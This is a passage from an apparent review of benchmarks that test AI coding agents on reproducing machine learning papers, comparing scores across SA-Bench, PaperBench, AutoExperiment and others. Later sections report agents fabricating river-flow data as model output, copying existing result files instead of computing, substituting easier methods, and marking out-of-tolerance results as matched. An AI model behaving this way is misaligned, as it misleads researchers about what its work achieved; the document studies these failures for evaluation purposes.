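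The high scores weaken the claim that agents earn their points mainly from standard code. Under the invented rubric's weights, an agent scoring 93 would have passed at least 81 percent of the new-method requirements. The actual share of weight on new methods is unknown, but an agent could fail most of those requirements and still score 93 only if that share were small. The FRE rubric, at least, gives substantial weight to implementing the methods.

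A judge's pass is still weaker evidence than a passed unit test. In SciReplicate-Bench, about half of the functions ran but returned the wrong answer, and some of those would probably have looked correct to a reader. Starace and colleagues didn't test Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, so its accuracy on PaperBench code is unknown. If it tends to accept plausible mistakes, the scores are too high, possibly more so for new methods, where subtle errors are harder to spot.

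Contamination may also have raised the scores. All 20 papers are from 2024, and almost all have public code. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for contamination to affect the models they tested, but warned that it could inflate later models' scores.

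## SA-Bench: experimental protocol scores lower than method

PaperBench gives a single score to code that mixes a paper's new method with its experiments. SA-Bench scores the two separately, and agents averaged 0.244 out of 1 on claims about methods and 0.160 on claims about experimental protocol. Most protocol claims concern datasets, baselines and metrics, so if novelty were the main obstacle, you would expect agents to score higher on protocol than on methods.

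Hu and colleagues published the benchmark in August 2026 to measure what they call *semantic drift*, where generated code runs but departs from what the paper describes. For example, an agent might replace a paper's loss function with a more common one and still train a model without an error. A model judge reads the code and compares it with the paper's claims, but the code is never run.

### Four types of claim

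The 30 papers come from three large machine learning conferences in 2025 (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Each paper has between 22 and 94 claims. One paper, on an image generator called NFIG, has examples of all four types. NFIG builds a picture one frequency band at a time, from broad shapes (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies).

- *Numerical values* (523 claims in the benchmark): train NFIG with a batch size of 768 for 350 epochs, then generate each image in 10 steps with certain sampling settings.
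- *Method and formulas* (503 claims): represent each frequency band with the closest available token and carry the remaining error over to the next band.
- *Experimental protocol* (300 claims): compare NFIG with another image generator, VAR-16, on the ImageNet picture collection, using two measures of how well each one preserves low, middle and high frequencies.
- *Step order* (165 claims): train the network that turns images into tokens, then train the generator on those tokens, then generate images from low to high frequency.

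In symbols, the method claim for each band after the first is

$$v_i = \arg\min_{v}\big\|(R_{i-1}+f_i)-Z(v)\big\|^2, \qquad R_i = R_{i-1}+f_i-Z(v_i)$$

Here f_i is the content of band i, Z(v) is the content that token v stands for, and R is the error left over so far. Suppose each band is a single number, the first band is 10, and the closest token stands for 9. The leftover is then 1. If the next band is 4, the program should add the leftover and look for the token closest to 5. If an agent forgets the leftover, its code would still run but would look for the token closest to 4.

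A programmer could write this step in a few lines. The protocol claim needs a second image generator, a dataset loader and two measures.

### How the types relate to new and standard code

Hu and colleagues derived the four types by reading a judge's explanations for 312 failed PaperBench requirements and grouping the failures by cause. They weren't trying to separate new code from standard code, so the types match that distinction only roughly.

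Method claims are the closest match for new-method code, though some describe standard components. Human reviewers rejected about 17 percent of all drafted claims, some because they described cited work.

Protocol claims are mostly about standard code. Ablations are an exception, because they remove part of the new method to see whether it matters, and an agent can't run them without that method. One measure in the NFIG claim, which weights the three frequency ranges by 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, also looks specific to that paper.

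Numerical and step-order claims include plenty of both kinds of code. For SAM 2, Meta's model for picking out objects in images and video, one "numerical" claim describes the whole layout of the image encoder. One "step order" claim covers the three phases in which people and the model annotated the training videos together, and that process is arguably part of the paper's contribution.

The reviewers' notes show that some labels are uncertain. One claim from a paper on the NaViL model described which parts of the network to freeze during training. The reviewer called it "an experimental protocol (training recipe)" but labeled it as method. Another NaViL claim, about which kinds of attention the network uses, was labeled as step order.

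### Scoring without running the code

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gives each claim one of five scores:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faithful | The code does everything in the claim |
| 0.75 | Minor deviation | A learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.001 |
| 0.5 | Important part missing | Two of three baselines are present |
| 0.25 | Core replaced | A different loss function from the paper's |
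| 0 | Absent or contradictory | None of the baselines is present |

Before a claim reaches the judge, a program searches the repository for matching code. Simple rules then score about 30 to 40 percent of claims as zero, for instance when the search finds nothing. For the remaining claims, the judge receives the two best-matching pieces of code, along with instructions to prefer a lower score unless the code shows the specific mechanism.

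### Results for 12 combinations

Hu and colleagues tested four models in three scaffolds on all 30 papers, for 360 attempts in total. Two of the scaffolds, BasicAgent and OpenHands, are general-purpose. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third, PaperCoder, which plans the repository, analyses what each file needs and then writes the files in order. The agents had no internet access and a 45-minute limit per paper, although some PaperCoder runs lasted longer.

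| Scaffold and model | Numerical | Method | Order | Protocol | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.219 | 0.169 | 0.272 |
| BasicAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.379 | 0.308 | 0.204 | 0.180 | 0.268 |
| BasicAgent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.158 | 0.099 | 0.150 |
| BasicAgent, GPT-4o | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| PaperCoder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.470 | 0.299 | 0.226 | 0.209 | 0.301 |
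| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.339 | 0.278 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| PaperCoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.256 |
| PaperCoder, GPT-4o | 0.231 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.379 | 0.272 | 0.229 | 0.224 | 0.276 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.357 | 0.297 | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.282 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.243 |
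| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.082 |
| Average | 0.290 | 0.244 | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.221 |

Method scored higher than protocol in every row. The 12 rows share the same papers, claims and judge, so they aren't independent. But when each paper's scores are averaged over all 12 combinations, method still scores higher for 28 of the 30 papers, which is too lopsided to be chance. The two exceptions have only three and six protocol claims.

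Hu and colleagues' results contradict their statement that the full ordering, from numerical down to protocol, holds in all 12 combinations. Numerical claims scored below method claims for Gemini in BasicAgent and for GPT-4o in both BasicAgent and OpenHands, and step order tied with protocol for Gemini in OpenHands.

Copying a number from a paper ought to be the easiest task in the benchmark, but an agent can't set a batch size if it never sets up an experiment. The combinations where numerical claims fell behind often produced very little code. In OpenHands, GPT-4o wrote no Python files for at least six papers.

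PaperCoder's planning stage prompts the model to write a settings file containing the paper's hyperparameters. PaperCoder's average numerical score was 0.344, compared with 0.238 for BasicAgent, but its average method score was only slightly higher (0.262 compared with 0.237). So the scores depend partly on what the scaffold prompts the model to write.

### Size, or experiments left out?

Hu and colleagues attribute the ordering to size, since a protocol claim can require a whole baseline or dataset loader and a method claim only a few lines. Size can't be the whole explanation, because some numerical claims also contain many values, as the SAM 2 encoder claim does, yet numerical claims scored highest on average. SA-Bench gives partial credit, but only 3.7 percent of protocol claims scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 18.2 percent of method claims. About 45 percent of protocol claims scored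 zero, so roughly half scored exactly 0.25. These scores indicate that the judge usually found most of the experiment missing or different. If agents had usually written most of an experiment and got one detail wrong, many protocol claims would have scored 0.5 or 0.75.

The SAM 2 paper, for example, evaluates one task, following an object through a video, on nine datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenHands wrote an evaluation script for one dataset, a skeleton for another, and placeholder notes for the other seven. It finished after about 26 of the 45 minutes allowed. Hu and colleagues attribute the incomplete evaluation partly to the agent not knowing the dataset formats, which it couldn't look up without internet access, and partly to its treating evaluation as an afterthought.

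Many other runs ended early too. In BasicAgent, Claude averaged about 19 minutes per paper and GPT-4o just over two. BasicAgent also has a 150-step limit, which may have cut some runs short, but GPT-4o can hardly have run out of time.

*RECLAIM* found the same habit in a test where agents had to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers and could run experiments on GPUs. Unsuccessful attempts used 29 percent of their computing allowance on average.

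Protocol scores also trailed method scores by less in OpenHands than in BasicAgent. Claude's gap fell from 0.138 to 0.048, as its protocol score rose and its method score dropped slightly. DeepSeek's gap fell from 0.128 to 0.068. That a change of scaffold narrowed the gap this much suggests it doesn't come purely from what these models are able to code.

A test of *ReproAgent* suggests one reason agents leave out experiments. The system extracts a list of requirements from the paper and checks the code against it throughout the run. On a PaperBench paper about adapting image classifiers, it scored 53.8 with the list and 21.3 without it. Without the list, the agent still wrote a runnable framework but left out the baselines and ablations that the paper names. It also left out some of the switches for variants of the method, so the omissions weren't limited to standard code.

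The judging procedure may exaggerate the gap. Code for one formula often fits in a single snippet, whereas an experiment may be spread over a data loader, several baselines and an evaluation script. A judge that sees only two snippets could mark the other parts as missing even when the agent implemented them correctly, which would lower the protocol score.

### What this means for novelty

The result is evidence that a paper's new method isn't always the part agents get most wrong. It doesn't rule out an effect of novelty, because the method and protocol claims differ in size and in how much attention agents give them. SA-Bench also doesn't label method claims as new or borrowed, so the two can't be compared directly.

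SAM 2 again shows why such labels would help. To follow an object through a video, the model uses a purpose-built form of attention to compare the current frame with stored features from earlier frames. Claude replaced this with ordinary self-attention over all the frames joined together. It also replaced the paper's image encoder, Hiera, with a more common network, ViT. The memory mechanism is specific to SAM 2, but Hiera comes from earlier research, so an unusual borrowed component may cause the same trouble as a new one.

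The 13 papers that introduce a new algorithm or architecture averaged 0.269 on method claims, while the two that mainly compare existing methods averaged 0.290, the highest of any group. This would fit with novelty making coding harder, but the difference is tiny and the higher average is based on only two papers. Hu and colleagues attribute it to the explicit formulas in the comparison papers.

### Why claims scored zero

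Of the 17,892 scores, 7,034 were zero. Hu and colleagues sorted these by searching the explanations for certain keywords. The three largest categories were:

- *Mismatched implementation* (40.8 percent): the code uses names from the claim but does something else.
- *Stub or placeholder* (16.2 percent): the agent acknowledged the requirement but left it unfinished.
- *Missing outside knowledge* (8.0 percent): the claim needs a baseline or dataset that the paper names without explaining, such as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

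Another 3.7 percent mention the claim only in comments or similar text, and about 30 percent don't fit any one category.

The outside-knowledge category clearly concerns standard code. The label is probably too specific about the cause, though, since agents may know PPO and still not write it. The two larger categories could apply to either kind of code, and Hu and colleagues don't break them down by claim type.

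The mismatch figure is also hard to reconcile with the scoring procedure. If the simple rules gave zero to at least 30 percent of all claims, they produced at least about 5,400 of the zeros. The judge then gave at most about 1,700, but the mismatch category alone contains about 2,900, supposedly all cases where the judge found related code and rejected it. Perhaps the rules generate explanations that contain the same keywords. Whatever the reason, these percentages only weakly support the conclusion that agents attempt most requirements and get them wrong.

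### Other ratings of method and experiments

In two other evaluations, protocol was not weaker than method. Seo and colleagues asked people to list the key elements of papers and check which ones PaperCoder had implemented. PaperCoder covered 80 percent of the method elements and 79 percent of the evaluation elements. This measures whether an element is present, so a wrong formula could still count. Many of the errors came from data processing, where papers often leave out details of formats and preparation.

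In *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), experts rated code from four systems, all using Claude Opus 4.5, on a ten-point scale. All four got a higher rating for "Exp." than for "Method". PaperCoder, for example, got 5.12 and 4.67. All four got their lowest rating for "Param.", which presumably means parameters, whereas numerical claims did best in SA-Bench.

The paper's text and table describe the three ratings differently, so "Exp." may not mean quite the same as protocol in SA-Bench. The experiments were also smaller, with two datasets per paper, compared with nine for a single task in SAM 2. If agents do worse on experiments mainly when there are many to write, these results and SA-Bench's could both be right.

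### How far to trust the scores

Hu and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen scores by hand and agreed with the judge on about 87 percent. Most disagreements were over method claims, where it can be hard to decide whether an algorithm is incomplete (0.5) or lacks its core (0.25).

Errors of that kind are unlikely to explain the gap. Only 18.2 percent of method claims scored 0.5 or higher. If the judge had been one level too generous on all of them, the average would fall by about 0.046, to just under 0.20, still above the protocol average of 0.160. The manual check is less reassuring about protocol claims, because the reviewers compared each score with the evidence that the search had retrieved and might not have noticed relevant code that it missed.

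The low overall scores on SA-Bench are a poor measure of how much of a paper agents can implement. The best score was 0.301, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.7 percent on the code-only version of PaperBench in *ReproAgent*, a system from largely the same research team. The papers and scaffolds differ, but strict grading probably explains some of the gap. Comparisons between types of claim within SA-Bench are more useful than the absolute numbers.

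The four models were also well short of the best available in 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Claude's average scores were about twice GPT-4o's, but every model's protocol score was between 63 and 69 percent of its method score, so these results show no sign that the gap closes as models get stronger. Stronger models than these could still plausibly close it by working longer and finishing more of the experiments.

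## Coding agents that rebuild scientific machine learning papers from the text

SA-Bench grades code without running it. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, instead judged agents by the results their code produced. All twelve attempts succeeded, in contrast to the low scores from 2025. However, an agent can reach a paper's result without using the paper's method, and the four papers in this study were unusually good candidates for replication.

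### The four papers

Scientific machine learning applies machine learning to problems in physics and engineering, usually together with the equations that govern them. A typical method might solve a differential equation, estimate a physical constant or find the equation that describes a set of measurements.

Two of the papers, both from 2017, are about physics-informed neural networks (PINNs). As *Lang-PINN* (2025) explains, training penalises such a network for violating the governing equation or its boundary conditions. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the loss looks like this:

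$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat u(t_i,x_i)-u_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f(t_j,x_j)^2, \qquad f = \hat u_t+\lambda_1 \hat u\,\hat u_x-\lambda_2 \hat u_{xx}$$

Here û is the network's output, u_i is a known value, and the subscripts t and x stand for derivatives in time and space. The first sum measures the error at points with known values. The second sum measures how far û is from satisfying the equation at other points. The first paper, PINN-I, fixes the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ and solves for û. The second paper, PINN-II, also learns the coefficients from data. The network and optimiser are standard, so most of the code for the new method calculates f, which takes a few lines in a modern library.

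The third paper, from 2016, introduced SINDy, which starts with measurements of a changing system and a long list of candidate terms, such as x, xy and z², and finds an equation that uses only a few of those terms. The fourth, which Bilionis co-wrote in 2023, is about physics-informed information field theory (PIFT), which produces a probability distribution over possible physical fields instead of a single answer.

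Hans and Bilionis chose these papers because their results take different forms, including error figures, coefficients, probability distributions and the shapes of trajectories. They didn't choose them to be a representative sample or to be hard to code.

### From a paper to a list of targets

The agent was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4 at its "Extra High" reasoning setting. It received each paper's LaTeX source, including the figures, and any datasets the paper provided or referred to. It ran on a laptop and could send heavier jobs to a university cluster. Its instructions prohibited using the authors' code. It worked on each paper in three independent runs that shared no files.

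The agent followed Paper-replication, a workflow consisting of written instructions and scripts. It first read the source and looked at images of the pages, then listed every computational claim as a separate target. The agent had to record an acceptance rule for each target before judging its own output. For example, a rule could allow an error of up to 10 percent in a coefficient or require a trajectory to have the right overall shape.

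The agent then writes out its understanding of the method. Where the paper leaves something out, the agent records an assumption and a way to test it. It works on one target at a time, and a script logs every substantive run, including failed ones. A result counts as matched only if it is linked to the code, settings and random seed that produced it, compared with the paper, and included in the final report.

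Scripts check that these records exist and agree with each other. A run is complete only when every target is matched and the report is finished.

### Twelve complete runs

The agent recorded 158 targets over the twelve runs and matched all of them. The table gives the number of targets in each run and Hans and Bilionis's estimate of the typical time. The last column counts executions that the agent later discarded or replaced.

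| Paper | Targets in each run | Typical time | Replaced executions, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 2.2 hours | 3 |
| PINN-I | 8, 8, 8 | 5.0 hours | 11 |
| PINN-II | 9, 9, 15 | 6.9 hours | 10 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 1.9 hours | 1 |

The 158 targets include many repeats because each paper had three runs. Hans and Bilionis grouped the targets by claim, which left 50 claims to compare. Runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours each. The study does not report their cost in dollars.

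Human help was minimal. After the opening prompt, the agent received up to ten prewritten messages, which told it to reopen its files and continue until it had matched every target but contained no scientific advice. Hans and Bilionis don't report how many the agent needed to finish.

The perfect score is less impressive because the agent chose the targets and wrote the acceptance rules itself. It also had instructions to keep going until everything matched. It could have recorded a target as unmatched, which would have left the run incomplete, but it never did.

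Hans and Bilionis therefore ran a separate check with error limits that the agent hadn't chosen. They took 13 numerical claims and set a limit for each, based on the accuracy reported in the papers. Three runs gave 39 values, and 37 were within their limits. The agent had marked the other two as matched, but one solution of the Schrödinger equation had an error of 4.8 percent against a limit of 1 percent, and one coefficient in a fluid-flow equation was off by 16.4 percent against a limit of 10 percent.

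Accuracy also varied a lot between runs. The error in λ₂ for Burgers' equation, with clean data, was 7.3 percent in one run, 0.14 percent in another and 0.014 percent in the third. To compare such numbers, Hans and Bilionis calculate the *headroom*:

$$h = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{maximum allowed error}}{\text{actual error}}\right)$$

Headroom measures how far an error is below its limit, in factors of ten, and is negative if the error exceeds the limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the three errors have headrooms of about 0.14, 1.85 and 2.85. From the spread, they estimate that a value from another run would have a 79 percent chance of being within its limit for PINN-I, 90 percent for PINN-II and 73 percent for SINDy. The SINDy estimate is very uncertain because it uses only one numerical claim.

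The runs also differed in what they required for a match. For the two PINN papers, all three runs used the same type of acceptance rule for only 9 of 19 claims. For a table of errors, one run might require reproducing the numbers, while another might require only a pattern, such as errors that fall as the amount of data grows. The pattern can be much easier to match.

### Mistakes along the way

The agent eventually matched every target, so the study has no final failures to sort into new-method and routine errors. The closest substitute is the 25 replaced executions, 21 of which were for the PINN papers. Eleven came from one run of PINN-I that needed 71 executions. The other two runs of that paper needed 12 each, with none replaced. The same agent evidently needed little correction to get the method working in some runs and a lot in another.

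Hans and Bilionis list the reasons for such corrections: a missed detail of the method, a step the paper left unclear, a wrong but plausible choice, or an unstable run. They don't count the replaced executions by cause, so we can't tell how many involved the new method.

The PINN papers point to public data files but don't give the random seeds or the exact points used for training. One SINDy example omits the amount of noise, the sampled parameter values and the settings for estimating derivatives. Another uses trajectories from a simulation of flow past a cylinder but doesn't include them. Without them, the agent could match the form of the equation and the shape of the motion, but nobody could check the coefficients digit by digit.

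These gaps concern data and settings. The central equations are all in the text, which probably helped. PINN papers aren't always so clear. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested whether agents do better with a structured research record designed for them, and on a PINN paper the success rate rose by 19.5 percentage points over the baseline. The study's explanation is that the training process is complex, with hyperparameters that interact in ways a PDF describes only at a high level.

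### The right result from the wrong method

Hans and Bilionis warn that an agent may count a result from a substitute method as a successful replication. For example, a target might require solving Burgers' equation with an error below 1 percent. An agent could use a long-established method that divides space and time into a fine grid, get an error of 0.1 percent and draw the same plot as the paper without using a neural network.

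The workflow compares digital fingerprints of the agent's output files with those of the paper's figures, which catches direct copies but not altered ones. It also requires a record of which parts of the method the agent implemented and which passages or equations justify them. If the agent can't justify a component from the paper or from a recorded assumption, the result doesn't count.

This makes an accidental substitution less likely and easier for a reader to find. But the agent writes the record itself, and the scripts check only that the record is present and consistent, not that the code implements the paper's mathematics. Hans and Bilionis saw no copying of the paper's material in their runs. They didn't run the agent without the workflow, so we don't know how often it would have substituted a method, or whether the checks prevented any substitutions.

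Other tests show that the risk remains with newer models. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce figures from 100 papers without seeing the originals. One figure shows a search for promising molecules, using a network that can turn any point in its learned space back into a molecule. Codex with GPT-5.5 built a simplified version that couldn't do this, so every molecule in its figure came from the dataset. Another figure tests whether an agent called Voyager can apply skills it learned by exploring to new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 hand-coded the skills, including ones that solved the tasks. Falck and colleagues picked these examples because their own agent did much better on them, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

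Agents sometimes skip the computation. In *KISS* (2026), a test of Earth-science simulations, some agents made up river-flow data and presented it as the output of a model. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) looked at 30 scripts that copied a paper's results instead of computing them. In 12 of the 30, the agent had used result files already in the repository. A model judge designed to catch such scripts accepted 3 of the 30 as genuine.

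An honest run can also be misleading. One paper in *RECLAIM* proposes a method called LayerNorm Scaling and reports a perplexity of 25.76 for a small language model (lower is better). The paper's released code had a bug that prevented the method from being applied. An agent found and fixed the bug and got 24.93. But its baseline, which didn't use the method, got 25.07, also better than the paper's figure. A check that required only a perplexity of 25.76 or lower would have passed the baseline.

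A matched result therefore shows that the agent has some way of producing the result. Confirming that it implemented the new method requires reading the code or testing the part that is supposed to make the difference. A missed target doesn't prove that the agent implemented the method incorrectly, either. In 76 of *RECLAIM*'s 400 runs, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and still missed the target, and the benchmark can't separate the agent's errors from ordinary variation between runs.

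### How much this offsets the 2025 scores

The study shows that a 2026 agent can take a paper without code, write a working program, run it and reproduce most of the reported results. The best agents in the original PaperBench tests reproduced almost none of the reported results. Some of the difference is surely because GPT-5.4 is much newer than the models in those tests, but the papers and the grading also changed.

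The age of the papers matters most in judging whether agents can write code for a new method. PINNs were new in 2017 but have since become common, as IQL did. *OpenPINN/PINO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public framework in which the user specifies the equations and then selects a model, loss and optimiser. An agent that writes a PINN today may be repeating code it saw many times in training. Falck and colleagues found that every agent they tested did worse on more recent papers. They suggest that newer papers appear less often in training data and need more computing power.

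Scientific machine learning papers may not be any easier to rebuild than other machine learning papers. In the same tests, papers that apply AI to science were generally harder than machine learning papers. However, the agents in those tests had one hour and a seventh of a GPU for each figure, whereas Hans and Bilionis's agent could work for half a day and use a cluster. Their agent completed PIFT and SINDy on the laptop, which suggests that the experiments in those papers are small by current standards.

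The grading was also less strict than PaperBench's. In each run, the agent chose its own targets, between 8 and 25 of them, while a PaperBench rubric can have hundreds of requirements that the agent never sees. Nobody knows how these twelve replications would score on such a rubric.

*RECLAIM* used recent papers and stricter grading, and agents did much worse on it. It fixed the target before each run and had a separate model audit the evidence. For 33 papers from 2025 whose authors had released no code, the best agent reproduced 5 results, or 15 percent. In one of these runs, an agent replaced the required method with another because it was the "cleanest to implement". But the benchmark left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the gap between 15 and 100 percent can't be attributed to the papers and grading alone.

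PIFT is probably the most useful of the four papers for judging new-method code, since it is the most recent and likely has far fewer public implementations than PINNs or SINDy. All three runs reproduced its main patterns. For example, the data determined one coefficient of a physical equation but left another uncertain, as in the paper. The runs matched patterns rather than exact numbers, and the agent wrote the rules for accepting a match. Hans and Bilionis have published all twelve workspaces, so an outside expert could check whether the PIFT code implements the paper's method.

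## Other explanations for low scores on new methods

A model can score poorly on new-method code for reasons that have little to do with novelty. The function may be long, the paper may leave out details, or the model may be old. Three more tests help to separate these causes. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoExperiment, which removes up to five functions at a time from a repository. *MLAlgo-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has models implement established algorithms instead of new ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of that benchmark, to test whether agents can run existing code. The table compares these tests with the earlier ones.

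| Test | What the model receives | What it must write | Grading | Is standard code tested alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReplicate-Bench | Part or all of a paper, and a repository with one function removed | That function | Output must match the original's on ten test cases | No |
| LMR-Bench | A paper and a repository with one function removed | That function | About three unit tests, plus a model judge | A few metrics, without separate scores |
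| NanoGPT speedrun | A working training script, usually with hints | One record's improvements | Training time | Some tuning and engineering, without separate scores |
| RExBench | A paper, its repository and an expert's instructions | An extension of the paper | Results must match the expert's | Yes, but only 12 tasks with rough labels |
| PaperBench | A paper and clarifications | A whole repository | Model judge with a rubric | Yes, within the same score |
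| SA-Bench | A paper | A whole repository | Model judge reads the code | Yes, roughly, as experimental protocol |
| Scientific machine learning study | A paper's source and data | A whole repository | Mostly the agent's own acceptance rules | Yes, without separate scores |
| AutoExperiment | A paper without its results, and a repository with one to five functions removed | Those functions | Experimental results within 5 percent of the original's | Perhaps, but the functions have no labels |
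| MLAlgo-Bench | A description of a known algorithm or competition solution | A module or a full program | Performance close to a reference | Only established methods |
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | A paper's code, data and instructions file | Only repairs | Answers to questions about the results | Running it, but not writing it |

No test in the table isolates both kinds of code, matches them for size and grades them the same way. RExBench and SA-Bench come closest, but their categories differ in how much code each task needs.

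### The number of functions

AutoExperiment uses 85 functions, averaging 26 lines each, from four papers that other researchers had already replicated. The agent fills in the missing functions, runs the paper's experiments and reports the results. It passes only if every result is within 5 percent of what the original code produces.

The table gives pass rates with one and two functions removed. The last column is the first pass rate squared, which is the expected rate for two functions if the model's chances on each were independent.

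| Model | One function removed | Two removed | Two removed, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

The pass rate falls by 70 to 90 percent when two functions are missing instead of one, even though the ideas are no newer. Most of this fall is expected because the agent must get both functions right, so the probabilities of success multiply. The actual scores are slightly lower than this calculation predicts, but Kim and colleagues tested only 94 pairs, so a score near 10 percent has a standard error of about three percentage points. The agents also had the same limits for every task (50 steps, 30 minutes and one dollar), although a pair of functions affects more experiments than a single one. With five functions removed, most models passed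 almost no tasks.

A test that requires everything to be right can therefore give a very low score to a fairly accurate model. *EXP-Bench* (2025) shows a similar pattern. Agents scored 20 to 35 percent on single aspects of an experiment, such as the design or the implementation, but completed only 0.5 percent of experiments. An agent with a 27 percent chance of getting each of four independent steps right would also succeed about 0.5 percent of the time. This effect doesn't explain low scores on PaperBench or SA-Bench, which give credit for each requirement or claim.

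The length of a function may also affect scores. In MLAlgo-Bench, failed implementations of known algorithms tended to be longer than successful ones for both models Wang and colleagues examined. The regression on LMR-Bench showed a similar association, but it was not statistically significant. Harder algorithms usually need more code, though, so length may just be a sign of difficulty.

A model that restores a single masked function in AutoExperiment may have learned very little from the paper's description of the method. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3 percent of tasks with the paper and 34.1 percent without it, a difference of one task. Kim and colleagues found that the agents could often work out the missing code from the functions around it. The paper became more useful as they removed more code, and with four functions missing, agents without the paper passed no tasks.

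Chance also affects these scores. GPT-4o's pass rate on single functions rose from 35.3 to 48.2 percent when only one of five attempts had to succeed. For about one function in eight, then, the model could produce a working answer but didn't do so reliably.

### Algorithms that are no longer new

If novelty were the main obstacle, models should do well on algorithms that programmers have used for years. MLAlgo-Bench has 121 tasks based on such algorithms. Of these, 66 come from scikit-learn, a widely used library of traditional methods such as decision trees, and 55 come from LabML, an educational site that explains deep learning methods with code. The model must write each algorithm from a detailed description, without calling a ready-made version. Its code passes if, after training, it performs about as well in tests as a reference implementation.

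Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 59 of the 121 tasks (48.8 percent), while GPT-4o passed 38 percent. Models usually managed logistic regression and decision trees but often failed on support vector machines, gradient boosting and variants of the transformer. These methods were all well known by 2024, so a model from that period could fail about half the time even when the method wasn't new.

Wang and colleagues also removed the descriptions and gave two models only the remaining instructions, such as the names of the required classes and functions. On the scikit-learn tasks, GPT-4o-mini's pass rate rose from 30.3 to 37.9 percent, and that of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model, rose from 42.4 to 44.8 percent. The models had evidently already learned these algorithms, and a long description may have lowered their pass rates. On the less common deep learning tasks, each model passed two fewer tasks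 without the description. This is consistent with models needing descriptions more for unfamiliar methods, but a difference of two tasks out of 55 is weak evidence.

The benchmark's other 97 tasks come from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The model receives a description of a leading competitor's solution and must write the whole program, from data processing to predictions. Most solutions combine well-known methods, and the model may use libraries for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed only 21 of these tasks (21.6 percent). Models made few mistakes calling the libraries but often failed at processing the data, which is standard code.

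Here, removing the description of the solution raised GPT-4o-mini's pass rate from 10.3 to 30.9 percent and Qwen's from 7.2 to 28.9 percent. Without the description, a model can choose any approach that works, including a much simpler one. Following a specified method is apparently harder than getting an acceptable result some other way. Tests of new-method code nearly always require the specified method, so low scores may partly reflect difficulty following detailed instructions rather than difficulty with novelty.

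The agent scaffold AIDE, which let GPT-4o revise its Kaggle programs up to five times, made a similar difference, raising the pass rate from 16.4 to 42.3 percent. But on the 12 tasks that GPT-4o solved both with and without AIDE, the programs written with AIDE followed the described solution less closely.

*ARBench*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, also tests models on known algorithms. Its 300 tasks allow basic numerical tools but forbid libraries that already contain the algorithm. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 66.3 percent. It passed at least 80 percent of the easy tasks in both halves of the benchmark, but no model reached 30 percent on the hard ones. In LMR-Bench, where the functions come from research papers, o4-mini passed 43 percent. That is well between its scores on ARBench's easy and hard tasks, so the difficulty of the functions could explain it without their novelty.

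Neither benchmark is a matched control for the tests of new methods. Their tasks start from an empty file instead of a repository. MLAlgo-Bench also uses descriptions that annotators rewrote to be clear and complete, whereas a research paper leaves gaps. Its grading is more lenient in one respect, because an algorithm whose outputs differ from the reference's can still pass if it performs about as well. Established algorithms are also only one kind of standard code, so a score on them is weak evidence of how well a model writes other kinds, such as a data loader.

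Wang and colleagues originally planned to use research papers for their benchmark, and tried to isolate methods from them along with the matching code. Most papers were too abstract, and the models produced no successful implementations, compared with a success rate of 48.8 percent on known algorithms. The known algorithms came with much better descriptions, so the details missing from the research papers, rather than the novelty of the methods, could account for the whole difference. The benchmark's paper also doesn't report how many research papers they tried or with which models.

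### Details that the paper omits or gets wrong

A paper's description of its method can also differ from what its code does. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from 72 papers, using users' complaints on GitHub and reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. They excluded ordinary bugs, settings that a user can change, and small safeguards such as adding a constant to a denominator.

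In one example, a paper adjusts a layer's output f with two learned quantities, a scale σ and a shift μ:

$$f_{\text{new}} = \sigma f + \mu$$

The code first passes both σ and μ through a sigmoid function, which puts them between 0 and 1. If f is 3, σ is 2 and μ is −1, the paper's formula gives 5. In the code, σ becomes about 0.88 and μ about 0.27, so the result is about 2.91. A programmer who followed the paper exactly would fail a unit test based on the authors' code.

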